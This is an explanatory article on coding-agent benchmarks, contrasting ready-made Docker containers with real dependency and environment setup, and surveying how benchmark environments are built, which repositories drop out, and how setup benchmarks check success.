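# Ready-made containers versus real dependency and build setup in tests of coding agents

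## What a ready-made container contains and what setup involves

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks. In most of these benchmarks, the agent starts on a system where someone has already put a copy of the project, installed the other software it needs and confirmed that its tests run.

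Outside a benchmark, that preparation is a separate task, which programmers call environment setup. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as configuring a system to work with an arbitrary project, such as a repository (a project's code and its history) just copied from the code-hosting site GitHub. A well-kept project should need only one or two commands, but many need far more. *EnvBench* cites work by Storks and colleagues (2023) in which people reproducing language-processing research found setup the hardest part and could spend several hours on it. It also cites a 2020 survey by Aghajani and colleagues in which 63% of developers said inappropriate installation instructions were a prevalent concern.

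### How an issue-fixing test works

The usual format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, a user's ticket reporting a bug or requesting a feature, that the project's developers resolved with code changes and tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. On average, the issues are about 195 words long, the codebases have about 438,000 lines, and the developers' fixes changed about 33 lines.

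To grade a patch, a program applies it to the snapshot and runs the developers' tests, which the agent has not seen. Suppose the issue reports that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. The developers' test calls the function with an empty list, so it fails on the snapshot and passes once the bug is fixed. This is called a fail-to-pass test, and every task has at least one. Tasks also have further tests, a median of 51, to check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and all of these tests pass, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

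The format has spread well beyond its first 12 projects. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors in Java and other languages, and harder ones such as SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), it did so partly because the original contained vague issues, misleading tests and fragile environments.

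Marking a patch by running tests requires a working environment, because if one library is missing, the tests fail however good the patch is. Benchmark builders therefore have to produce a working environment for every task. These environments were first used for marking. The models that Jimenez and colleagues evaluated received source files as text and wrote a patch without ever running a command. Today's agents do run commands, and they start in an environment where the tests already work.

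### Images and containers

Benchmark builders usually store these environments with Docker, a program for packaging software together with the system it runs on. Docker's *Glossary* defines an image as an ordered collection of filesystem changes that doesn't change once built, and a container as a running instance of an image. Each container has its own writable layer, which Docker deletes with the container, so any number of agents can start from an identical system without altering it for the others. A Dockerfile is a text file of the commands a person would otherwise type to build the image. It starts from a base image, which may contain little more than an operating system.

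Docker's *Understanding the image layers* describes an example container image for a Python application, built in five layers. The first layer supplies basic commands and a package manager, a program that downloads and installs other software. The second installs Python, the third adds a file listing the packages the application requires, the fourth installs those packages, and the fifth adds the application's source code. An agent in a ready-made container starts with all five layers, while an agent that has to do the setup starts with only the first one or two, plus a copy of the source code, and must work out what the missing layers should contain.

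SWE-bench arranges its images in a similar stack. According to SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide*, there is one base image for all tasks, about 60 environment images for different Python configurations, and a separate image for each task on top. Storing them all takes about 2,000 gigabytes. The images are meant to give consistent results across machines. This is a sound goal, because if one agent's tests ran against a newer library than another's, nobody could tell how much of the difference in scores came from the agents.

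### The layers of setup

In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a specialised setup agent and sorted its work into recurring stages. Each stage relies on the ones before it and can fail in its own way.

System packages, which come first, are programs and libraries that belong to the operating system rather than to any one programming language. In a project called Auralis, Python's package manager installed the audio package sounddevice, but the package failed on first use because PortAudio, a system library it calls, was missing.

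The next component is the language runtime, the program that compiles or runs the code, along with its companion tools. The usual problem is having the wrong version. For example, the JavaScript runtime Deno is written in Rust, and its source requires Rust's 2024 edition, which version 1.75.0 of Cargo, Rust's build tool, does not support. A machine can therefore have Rust installed and still be unable to build Deno.

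HerAgent used more commands on project dependencies, the packages the project's own code needs, than on any other stage, averaging between 18 and 42 depending on the benchmark. One banking project required several incompatible versions of Flask, a Python web framework, and the installer failed.

Some packages contain code in C or another compiled language, and building them from source requires native build tools such as a compiler or CMake. When HerAgent tried to build the data-analysis library pandas from source, the build stopped because Python could not find mesonpy, the module that drives the compilation. Li and colleagues count this as a missing dependency rather than a missing tool, which suggests that the stages of setup overlap.

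A project may also need services, which are programs such as databases that must run in the background while the code runs. Apache Cassandra is itself a database, and the task was to start it and query its status. While preparing the tests, HerAgent hit an error in Cassandra's administration tool. A badly installed driver package and missing build files from two stages earlier had caused it.

The test tools come last. Even when everything else is set up correctly, the test runner has to find the right tests and ignore other files. In one template repository for new projects, the runner picked up a template file with a placeholder where a package name should be, and stopped with a syntax error. A project in several languages goes through the runtime and dependency stages once for each language.

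Eliseeva and colleagues wrote a fixed script that reads a project's configuration files, installs the version of Python or Java they specify and, for Python, runs the standard package installer. It set up 62 of 391 Python repositories (15.9%) and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin repositories (31.6%). They had already removed repositories that came with Docker files, some of which might have been easy to set up, and a few of the rest may be impossible for anyone to set up. But their Python check was lenient, because it looked only at whether the packages the code imports were present and ran no tests.

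### Manifests, lockfiles and version conflicts

A manifest is the file in which a project declares the packages it needs; in Python it is often called `requirements.txt`. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a manifest that lists only `pandas`. The package manager installs `pandas` and five others: `numpy`, `python-dateutil`, `pytz`, `tzdata` and `six`. These five are transitive dependencies, packages that the project needs only because another dependency needs them. Whoever wrote the manifest may never have heard of most of them.

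The list also changes over time. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.3* (2026), pandas has by default handled time zones with Python's standard library instead of pytz since version 3.0.0. A project whose code uses pytz but whose manifest lists only pandas may have installed and run for years, yet it can fail on a fresh machine with a recent pandas even though nobody has changed the project.

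A lockfile guards against this by recording the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. The sample file in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* lists cattrs at version 24.1.2 and its dependency attrs at 25.1.0, with a download address and a checksum to verify the file for each. Someone installing from it doesn't have to choose versions. But a Python lockfile covers only Python packages, so it would not have supplied PortAudio to Auralis, and many projects have no lockfile.

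Without one, the package manager has to find a set of versions that satisfies every requirement, and sometimes no such set exists. *Dependency Resolution*, in the manual for pip, Python's standard installer, gives an example with imaginary packages called coffee, tea and water. If coffee works only with one version of water and tea only with another, pip cannot install both and stops with a ResolutionImpossible error. The banking project's Flask requirements caused the same kind of version conflict. Finding a compatible set is NP-hard in general, as pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* notes, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, the harder part is often judging which requirement to relax, which depends on what the project does with the package.

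A conflict of this kind is easy to notice, but two packages can also install together without error and prove incompatible only when one calls the other.

### Node 17 and DataHub

The failure is also delayed in the example Li and colleagues use to motivate HerAgent, which involves setting up DataHub, an open-source catalogue for an organisation's data. DataHub combines Java services, Python tools and a JavaScript web frontend, which needs the Node runtime and the Yarn package manager. In the recorded attempt, the agent spends steps 1 to 3 on system and language packages. In steps 4 to 10 it starts the local services and installs Node and Yarn, choosing Node 17 at step 7. The installation succeeds, and the agent installs the frontend's dependencies in steps 11 and 12. The frontend fails to start when the agent checks it at step 14.

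The reason is that Node 17 was the first release with version 3 of OpenSSL, the library Node uses for encryption and for hashing, the computation of short fingerprints from data. Griggs warned in the release announcement, *Node v17.0.0 (Current)*, that OpenSSL 3 no longer allows some algorithms by default and that applications relying on them would stop with an error. DataHub's frontend used webpack, a tool that bundles JavaScript files for the browser and computes hashes as it does so. Li and colleagues write that OpenSSL 3 removes the hashing that webpack needs. They do not name the algorithm, but it was almost certainly MD4, which webpack's hash setting uses, according to Sentry's help page on this failure, *Error*. OpenSSL's *OSSL_PROVIDER-legacy* lists MD4 in an optional module, so the algorithm was moved rather than removed, and Node 17 has a command-line option to switch that module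 back on.

So the agent could have used the option or an older Node, provided it connected the hashing error at step 14 with the choice of runtime at step 7. Undoing the last command would not have helped, because Node 17 and everything installed under it would have remained. In Li and colleagues' illustration, an agent that repairs one command at a time spends steps 17 to 28 cleaning up and trying again. HerAgent instead goes back to the point before it installed Node and repeats the work from there.

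The agent could not have known the right version at step 7 from a general rule, because the right versions depend on the snapshot, and the instructions for a given snapshot can be incomplete or contradict themselves. In its developer guide for version 0.10.5, DataHub requires Java 11, warns against anything newer and gives no Node version, but the section on common errors recommends Java 1.8 for one particular fault. DataHub asked for Java 17 and Node 22 for version 1.1.0, and its current guide asks for Java 21 and Node 22. The correct Node release is now later than the one that broke the frontend in Li and colleagues' example.

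A successful install command is therefore weak evidence that a project works. It shows that the package manager installed the requested package, but not that the project needed that version or that a later install won't conflict with it. An agent can test for these problems only by building and running the project, which becomes possible near the end of setup, when the mistake may be many steps back. Even then, a frontend that starts may still fail on a page nobody opened, and a container that an agent repaired by hand may work only because of a setting the agent never recorded. To rule out such unrecorded settings, HerAgent finishes by rerunning its recorded steps in a fresh container and accepts the setup only if those steps are enough on their own.

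An agent given a ready-made container does no setup. Someone else has already chosen the runtime for the snapshot, resolved the version conflicts, and tracked down any build failures. The agent's issue-fixing score would be the same whether or not it could have done this work itself. That is a reasonable design for a benchmark meant to isolate code repair, and the score may lose little predictive value if people who use agents also give them working environments. If they don't, or if agents that repair code well are often poor at setup, the score could overstate what an agent will get done on an unfamiliar project.

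## How benchmark containers are made and which repositories drop out

### Inside a SWE-bench image

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, described SWE-bench's three layers of images while working to shrink them. Its example is a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The base image contains Ubuntu 22.04 (a version of Linux), many system packages, and conda, which installs different versions of Python. The environment image adds Python 3.6 and the packages Django needs. The task image adds Django's source code as it stood just before the fix, and installs Django from that copy. Copies of the code from around the same time need almost the same packages, so the 850 Django tasks share 12 environment images.

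Researchers at Princeton and staff at OpenAI created the Dockerfiles, which take their settings, including manually chosen software versions, from a table in SWE-bench's code. For the plotting library matplotlib, the table assigns Python 3.8 to releases 3.1 to 3.4 and Python 3.5 to releases 1.0 to 2.2. It also lists system packages to install first, which for the newer releases include ImageMagick, FFmpeg and much of the typesetting system TeX, presumably because some of matplotlib's tests draw text with TeX.

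The table leaves many package versions open, though. One line in the Django list is `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, which any later release satisfies, so two people who build the image a year apart may get different versions of it. If a package has disappeared from the download server, the build fails.

### Why builders store finished images

Storing the finished image avoids both problems, since everyone who downloads it gets the same files. Epoch AI set up a public registry, a server from which anyone can download the images. It holds images for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks, because the other four failed to build.

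Epoch AI's registry is also much smaller than the 2,000 gigabytes given in SWE-bench's guide. Docker stores each shared layer only once, and by that count the original images take up 684 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Epoch AI reduced this to 67 GiB, mostly by moving shared material into lower layers. Its images for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified take up 30 GiB. In the Django example, the top layer shrank from 330 to 40 megabytes when Epoch AI moved the project's history into the environment image.

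Speed was another reason to store the images. Epoch AI runs its evaluations on rented machines that start empty, so without a registry it would have to rebuild every image for every run. With the registry, it ran three models through SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 70 minutes each on one 32-core machine, or about 8 seconds per task. The OpenHands agent team had reported more than 10 minutes per task on one machine, though probably a less powerful one.

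Old software is hard to install even for people who know the benchmark well. Epoch AI's engineer tried to turn off pip's cache with `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR=1`, the setting that current documentation recommends. Some images then stopped building, and the engineer took about a day to work out the problem. The oldest tasks, such as a Django issue from 2015, use Python 3.5 and pip 10, and pip versions before 19 crash on that value. Setting the variable to 0 turns the cache off in both old and new versions, although it looks as if it would leave the cache on.

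An agent that had to set up the 2015 task from scratch could lose time to the same sort of fault, but a developer working on today's Django wouldn't run into it. Part of the difficulty that a ready-made container removes therefore exists only because benchmarks use old snapshots, and removing that part makes the test more realistic.

Containers also keep package server failures from affecting the score. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built tens of thousands of environments for training agents, and builds in their pilot study often timed out while downloading Python and other packages. If the agents being tested had to do those downloads, a slow server could turn a correct patch into a failed task. A score that combined setup and editing would also be hard to interpret, because an agent that installed everything but wrote a bad patch would get the same zero as one that could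 have written a good patch but never got the tests to run. Researchers who want to compare agents' skill at editing code have good reason to hold the environment fixed.

An image that builds may still not work. Epoch AI built all 500 images for SWE-bench Verified but, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, excludes 16 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Typical causes are tests that need network access and code that is incompatible with the package versions the task specifies. Such exclusions were fairly common. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. SWE-bench's developers have since repaired many of the faults, and later Anthropic evaluations used all 500 tasks.

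### Building environments automatically

Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, argue that manual work limited SWE-bench to 12 repositories. They wrote SetUpAgent, a program that uses a language model to produce environments from a list of repositories.

SetUpAgent first looks for the right Python version in the project's configuration file or, failing that, in other documents, taking the date of the issue into account. It then collects the README, the contributor guide, any web pages they link to, and the project's continuous integration (CI) files. The CI files are scripts that a service runs after each code change to install the project on a clean machine and test it. The language model extracts install and test commands from all this material. In the worked example, one command installs the system package Graphviz,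 another installs the packages listed in the project's requirements file, and a third starts the tests.

SetUpAgent adds a cut-off date to the install command (11 April 2022 in the example) so that the installer ignores any package released after the issue. That would protect an old project from later changes, such as pandas 3.0.0 no longer installing pytz by default.

Next, SetUpAgent runs the commands in a clean Ubuntu container that has common build tools but no Python packages. In the example from Vergopoulos and colleagues, the run stops because Python cannot find the rustworkx module. The model receives the commands and the error message, and adds a line that installs the module. It classifies each error as a problem with the Python version, the installation or the test command. SetUpAgent repeats this loop up to four times. At the end, the model checks the printed output to determine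 whether the tests ran properly, and a separate program counts the results. SetUpAgent accepts the environment if at least 95% of the tests pass.

Vergopoulos and colleagues used SetUpAgent to make two datasets, SWA-Bench and SWEE-Bench. SWA-Bench consists of applications, which people use directly, whereas SWE-bench has only libraries, which other programs use. SWEE-Bench draws on the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages and includes many little-known projects. The table starts with the repositories that had a suitable licence and at least one code change that resolved an issue and modified a test file.

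| Stage | SWA-Bench | SWEE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with a candidate task | 154 | 2,377 |
| Repositories where SetUpAgent built a working environment | 44 | 514 |
| Candidate tasks collected from those repositories | 1,527 | 2,115 |
| Tasks with a working environment | 893 | 1,513 |
| Tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test | 535 | 885 |

On its first attempt at a repository, SetUpAgent succeeded for 29% of the applications and 22% of the packages. Once it had one working environment for a repository, it could reuse the commands that built it for the repository's other snapshots, and its success rate on individual tasks rose to 58% for applications and 72% for packages. The final 885 SWEE-Bench tasks come from 366 repositories.

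The first-attempt rate is low partly because SetUpAgent spent only about 30 seconds on each application repository and, by default in the experiments, used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. A stronger model with more time would presumably have built more of these repositories.

Vergopoulos and colleagues also switched off parts of SetUpAgent to see which ones mattered. The full version built 44 of the 154 applications. Without the repair loop it built 11, so three quarters of the successes depended on running the commands and fixing what went wrong. It built 33 using only CI files and 15 using only text files such as the README. CI files already contain setup commands that the project's developers automated, so much of SetUpAgent's work was adapting those commands.

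### Larger pipelines

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to far more repositories. The team collected about 450,000 code changes linked to issues, from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories, and filtered them to about 153,400 candidate tasks. A language model read each project's installation files, wrote up to three recipes for installing it and revised them when a command failed. This gave a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The finished dataset has 21,336 tasks, about 14% of the candidates, from 3,468 repositories.

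Badertdinov and colleagues also tried an agent that worked interactively inside the container. It occasionally set up projects that the fixed procedure could not, but it needed far more computing resources, so they kept the fixed procedure. Some of the missing 69% of repositories were therefore left out to save computing resources. For the environments that worked, the pipeline recorded the exact version of every package so that versions would not change later, as SWE-bench's open version ranges allow.

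Fu and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to process about 572,000 code changes on 64 machines over two weeks. About 8% of the changes yielded a working environment, for a total of 45,320 environments from 12,800 repositories. Construction cost $891,000, or roughly $20 per working environment.

The 14% and 8% reflect more than setup success, because both pipelines also discard tasks without a fail-to-pass test. Fu and colleagues also discard environments that only appear to pass, for example because the test script contains a fixed result. SWE-rebench's 31% of repositories is closer to a measure of setup success and is near SetUpAgent's 22% and 29%.

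An environment that works on one machine may not work on another. When Fu and colleagues tried the SWE-rebench environments on their own machines, they kept about 18,800 of 21,300. In some of those they dropped, the developers' own fix would not run.

### Which repositories drop out

Every pipeline has a rule for when to stop trying to build a repository, and the repositories it abandons never become tasks. In *daVinci-Env*, one agent examines each failed build and decides whether another attempt is worthwhile. If it judges the environment unsolvable, the pipeline stops early. Fu and colleagues give two examples of such environments, those with conflicting dependencies and those that need unavailable Python versions. Resolving version conflicts is a large part of ordinary setup work, so this rule removes some of the projects that would best test whether an agent can do that work. Some of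 those conflicts may have no solution, but others may only have been too hard for the model that built the benchmark.

Vergopoulos and colleagues inspected five applications that SetUpAgent failed to build, all of which stopped with an error in the build process. For four, the installation instructions were at least two links away from the starting page. For three, the only documented way to run the tests used Docker containers, which SetUpAgent did not support. Two relied on makefiles, scripts that divide a build into many smaller steps. In one case SetUpAgent chose the wrong requirements file and then began installing missing test packages one at a time. Five cases are too few to show how common each cause is, but a developer joining any of these projects would face the same complications.

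Repositories that need difficult combinations of packages drop out too. *SetupX* (2026), which tests setup agents, classes the reinforcement-learning library acme as hard because it can work with both TensorFlow and JAX, two large machine-learning libraries, and needs closely matched versions. An agent failed to install acme after several attempts, so a pipeline that stops after a few would drop it.

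Some builders exclude difficult projects before trying to install anything. According to Vergopoulos and colleagues, an earlier dataset, R2E, used one default procedure for Python projects with a standard configuration file and dropped every project where that failed, which left 246 tasks. The pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) accepts only projects with package metadata, a test suite and fewer than 40,000 lines of Python, about a tenth of the average SWE-bench codebase. The size limit is practical because the pipeline's tasks ask an agent to rebuild a whole project from a description, but it excludes large systems.

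Repositories can also drop out when people build the environments by hand. *EnvAgent* (2026) points out that people have to maintain these environments as dependencies change, which may lead them to avoid repositories with complex or changing builds. SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 popular libraries, and more than half come from two of them.

Many repositories drop out for reasons unrelated to setup. Of the 8,000 packages that Vergopoulos and colleagues started with, 5,623 dropped out before SetUpAgent ran, for reasons such as having no repository that could be found on GitHub or no suitable licence. The requirement for tests also excludes projects that have none, regardless of how hard they are to get running.

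Benchmarks that test setup itself can instead favour repositories that are hard to configure. EnvBench, for example, leaves out those that a fixed script can configure. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) favours repositories that a screening agent could not configure within 10 steps. However, it takes the expected number of tests for each project from an environment built by a stronger coding agent, so it still excludes projects that the stronger agent could not set up.

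Whether a project counts as too hard thus depends on the model and budget used to build the benchmark. A repository that GPT-4o-mini could not install in four rounds may be easy for an agent in late 2026, but it will stay excluded until someone rebuilds the dataset.

### Whether the wider datasets change the scores

If the projects in the usual benchmarks are unusually tidy, agents should do worse on a wider selection. Vergopoulos and colleagues tested this with 535 tasks from each of their datasets and 535 from SWE-bench. They used two agents, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, and a direct prompt that gave the model the files that needed changing. These are the shares of tasks solved, from the preprint of March 2025:

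| Agent and model | SWA-Bench | SWEE-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.9% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o-mini | 8.4% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.8% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o | 10.2% | 15.1% | 16.6% |

With GPT-4o-mini, both agents scored about the same on all three datasets. The stronger models scored lower on SWA-Bench, which covers applications, than on SWE-bench. GPT-4o's score was 6.4 points lower, a relative fall of nearly 40%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 2.8 points lower. With 535 tasks in each set, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three or four points, so only GPT-4o's drop is clear. GPT-4o scored about the same on SWEE-Bench, which covers the widest range of projects, as on SWE-bench.

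In the preprint, Vergopoulos and colleagues summarise these results as success rates up to 40% lower, which matches GPT-4o's fall. They raise the figure to 60% in the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference.

Part of GPT-4o's drop from its SWE-bench score may be due to memorization. Every SWE-bench task dates from before the models' training data ended, so the fixes may have been in that data. On SWA-Bench, GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the tasks from before its training data ended and 7.2% of the later ones. On SWEE-Bench it solved almost the same share of each, 15.4% and 15.2%, perhaps because the training data contained less discussion of these lesser-known projects. Memorization can't explain the whole drop, because even the 12.2% on older SWA-Bench tasks is below the 16.6% on SWE-bench.

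The fixes are also larger, changing an average of 104 lines in SWA-Bench and 170 in SWEE-Bench, compared with 41 in SWE-bench. In all three datasets, GPT-4o solved fewer of the tasks with long fixes. Yet it did nearly as well on SWEE-Bench as on SWE-bench, possibly because SWEE-Bench projects are smaller and give an agent less to search through. They average 14,800 lines of code, compared with 321,000 in Vergopoulos and colleagues' count for SWE-bench.

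Badertdinov and colleagues found larger differences between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven models scored lower on the newer tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 11.3% to 9.3%. The researchers suspect that some models had seen the older tasks in training. But people had also checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a pipeline had assembled the newer ones, and the researchers warn that some of the new tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue text. The comparison can't separate these causes. These models are also much weaker than current ones, so the gaps may be different today.

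None of this measures the effect of leaving out projects that are hard to build. The agents always worked in finished environments, and repositories that SetUpAgent could not set up are missing from SWA-Bench and SWEE-Bench, just as they are from SWE-bench. To find out whether agents are also worse at repairing code in such repositories, someone would have to build the environments by hand and then run the usual test in them. The result is hard to predict, because a project that needs three languages and a database may also have bugs that are harder to trace, but a small, simple program can be just as difficult to install if its requirements file is out of date.

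## Tests that ask agents to set up a repository

Since December 2024, several research groups have published benchmarks in which the agent has to build a working environment for a repository. On six of these benchmarks, the best first results range from 6.7% to 86.0%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences between the benchmarks in the starting system, the kinds of output accepted, the repositories and the rules that decide whether an environment works.

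The first results are also old. Four of the six benchmarks were first run with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, or its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Newer agents do much better on the same repositories.

### Starting systems and required outputs

Milliken, Kang and Yoo (2024), in *Beyond pip install*, collected 40 Python repositories and wrote an agent called Installamatic to install them. Installamatic searches each repository for installation instructions, then writes a Dockerfile that installs the project and runs its tests. Because the Dockerfile names the base image, the agent also chooses the system the build starts from. If the build fails, the agent reads the log and can try twice to repair the Dockerfile. The 40 repositories needed 31 different combinations of installation and testing methods, so one fixed procedure would not have worked for most of them.

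Installamatic, using GPT-4o-mini, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 21 of the 40 repositories. Only 28.8% of all its attempts succeeded, and that is the success rate to expect from a single run.

*You Name It, I Run It* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) covered more languages. Its 50 projects, ten each for Python, Java, C, C++ and JavaScript, contain code in 14 languages. Its agent, ExecutionAgent, has to write one script that creates a container and another that builds the project and runs its tests. For OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, the first script started from Ubuntu 20.04 and installed 14 system packages, and the second configured the build, compiled the code and ran the tests. ExecutionAgent gets three attempts of up to 40 commands each and uses lessons from each attempt in the next. With GPT-4o-mini, it ran the tests of 33 projects, taking an average of 74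 minutes and costing an average of 16 cents per project. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent with the same model and budget, ran the tests of 4.

*Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent and a benchmark of 420 Python repositories, both also called Repo2Run. The agent starts in a container with Python 3.10 and can switch to another base image. It saves a snapshot before any command that might change the system and restores the snapshot if the command fails. At the end, an ordinary program converts the successful commands into a Dockerfile. With GPT-4o, Repo2Run succeeded on 361 repositories (86.0%). SWE-agent, which was designed to fix bugs, succeeded on 38 (9.0%).

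That comparison depends heavily on the required output. When Hu and colleagues removed the conversion program and had the language model write the Dockerfile itself, Repo2Run's successes fell from 361 to 58. Only 113 of SWE-agent's 420 Dockerfiles built. SWE-agent may have got more projects working in its live container than its score reflects, but failed to write working Dockerfiles for them.

Asking for a Dockerfile is still reasonable, because the file has to work when its steps are rerun in a fresh container. EnvBench gets the same benefit from a simpler output. Its agents return a shell script, which the benchmark runs in a fresh copy of a fixed base image.

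*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) grades the container itself, using 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux system. According to *Setup Bench*, the guide that accompanies the task files, each task consists of a base image, a written problem statement and a one-line command that tests for success once the agent has finished. Besides repository setup, the benchmark includes 15 database tasks and eight on background services. In five of the database tasks, a script alters the system before the agent starts, presumably to give it something to repair. Li and colleagues count 54 repository tasks in seven languages, which leaves 16 for resolving version conflicts.

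Arora and colleagues tested the OpenHands agent, which set up 21 to 31 of the 54 repositories (38.9% to 57.4%) and 3 to 8 of the 15 databases (20.0% to 53.3%). Each database task changes the score by almost 7 percentage points, so the database percentages are rough. The output is the container itself, so no rerun from a clean state exposes settings the agent didn't record.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the most demanding output. It uses 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine languages. For each issue, the agent receives the repository, the problem description and the developers' correct fix. It must return a Docker environment and a script that runs a fail-to-pass test. Like someone building a benchmark, the agent has to write the test as well as set up the environment.

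Fu and colleagues tried ten models in SWE-Builder, a control program that divides the work among four agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 37.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 35.5%. The choice of control program mattered more than the choice among the leading models. The average across models was 30.6% in SWE-Builder but 8.9% in RepoLaunch, which has a single agent and no automatic retry.

The table orders the benchmarks roughly by how much their success checks require. SetupBench comes last because its check differs from task to task.

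| Benchmark | Starting system | Output | Success check | Best first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench, 329 Python repositories | Ubuntu with six Python versions and packaging tools | Shell script | No imported package is missing | 6.7% |
| EnvBench, 665 Java and Kotlin repositories | Ubuntu with Java 11 and build tools | Shell script | The project compiles | 29.5% |
| Repo2Run, 420 Python repositories | Python 3.10 image, which the agent can change | Dockerfile | The test runner can find or run the tests | 86.0% |
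| Installamatic, 40 Python repositories | Agent chooses | Dockerfile | At least one test passes | 28.8% of attempts |
| ExecutionAgent, 50 projects | Agent chooses | Two scripts | Tests run, with results compared to CI logs | 66% ran tests, 34% matched exactly |
| Multi-Docker-Eval, 334 issues | Agent chooses | Docker environment and test script | The test fails before the fix and passes after it | 37.7% |
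| SetupBench, 93 tasks | Bare Linux | The container | One command per task | 57.4% of repositories, 53.3% of databases |

### Success checks from weak to strong

The weakest check a benchmark can use is whether the setup commands finish without an error, and EnvBench's results show that passing it is poor evidence of a working environment. GPT-4o, working as an agent that could run commands, produced scripts that finished without an error for 310 of the 329 Python repositories, but only 22 of the resulting environments passed EnvBench's own check.

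**Imports resolve.** For Python, this check uses pyright, which reads code without running it. Pyright reports every import for which it cannot find an installed package, and a single report fails the repository. The check is fast, which let Eliseeva and colleagues cover hundreds of projects. But an installed package can still fail to work. Pyright would have reported nothing in the Auralis example, where only a system library was missing. Such failures seem to be common. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, cites a comparison by the SetupX team in which 90% of repositories passed the static check but only 38% passed when a program imported the dependencies inside the container.

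**The code compiles.** For Java and Kotlin, which both run on the Java virtual machine (JVM), EnvBench builds the project with Maven or Gradle. Compiling is a stronger test than looking for packages. The compiler checks the project's code against the libraries it uses, so the build will usually fail if a library version lacks a function the code calls. A program that builds may still fail to start, for example because a configuration file or database is missing. Eliseeva and colleagues acknowledge that both of their checks miss problems that appear only at runtime.

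**Tests are found.** Repo2Run counts an environment as working if the Dockerfile builds and pytest, the usual Python test runner, can execute the tests, whether they pass or fail. Hu and colleagues chose this rule because some tests fail for reasons in the repository itself. According to Matter, the check in the released code is weaker, because it runs pytest in a mode that only imports the test files and lists the tests in them, without executing any. The 86.0% is therefore a high score on a fairly undemanding check. This check could have caught the fault in Auralis, because it fails if a test file imports a broken package. It would not detect that a database the tests need isn't running, or that a package is missing if the code imports it only inside a function.

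Installamatic counts a project as installed if its tests run and at least one passes, so a project with a thousand tests would count even if 999 failed. Milliken and colleagues call this rule imprecise. If parts of a project have different requirements, one part can pass while another doesn't work at all. But requiring every test to pass would reject good environments where, for example, a few tests need a key for an online service.

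Checks based on tests can also reject an installation that would satisfy a user. In one attempt at FastAPI, a framework for building web services, Installamatic followed the README's instructions for users of the package. Those instructions don't install pytest, so the tests could not run and the attempt failed. This is the right result if the goal is an environment for changing FastAPI's code, which is what a coding agent needs, but not if the goal is only to use FastAPI.

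**Results match CI.** The logs of a project's continuous integration service show how many tests passed, failed and were skipped on the developers' own setup. Bouzenia and Pradel compared these numbers with what ExecutionAgent's environments produced. For each number, they calculated

deviation = |agent's count − count in the log| ÷ count in the log × 100%,

and then averaged the three deviations. If the log shows 100 passing tests and the agent's environment gives 95, the deviation for passing tests is 5%.

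The same 50 runs score very differently depending on how much of this evidence counts:

| Requirement | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project builds | 41 | 82% |
| Its tests run | 33 | 66% |
| Average deviation from the log is below 10% | 29 | 58% |
| Results are identical to the log | 17 | 34% |

Deno, the JavaScript runtime, is one of the 33 projects whose tests ran. The log shows 1,446 passing tests, but only 474 passed in ExecutionAgent's environment, so a rule requiring only one passing test would have accepted that environment. The comparison also revealed that eight of 203 tests failed for Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, because the agent had not installed the Chromium browser those tests use.

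A difference from the log doesn't always mean a fault. For the interface library React, ExecutionAgent ran 9,764 tests while the log shows 5,509, perhaps because the developers' service runs only some of them in that job. Some tests also pass or fail at random. The formula is undefined when the log shows zero failures, as most of these logs do, so the 10% threshold should be treated as approximate. The method also takes a lot of work, since Bouzenia and Pradel inspected the scripts and results by hand to decide whether each project had been built and tested.

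In Multi-Docker-Eval, a fail-to-pass test must fail before the fix and pass after it in the same environment. A missing library would normally make the test fail both times, and a test that doesn't exercise the bug would pass both times. Either result would count as a failure. Issue-fixing benchmarks also need tests that fail before the fix and pass after it to grade patches.

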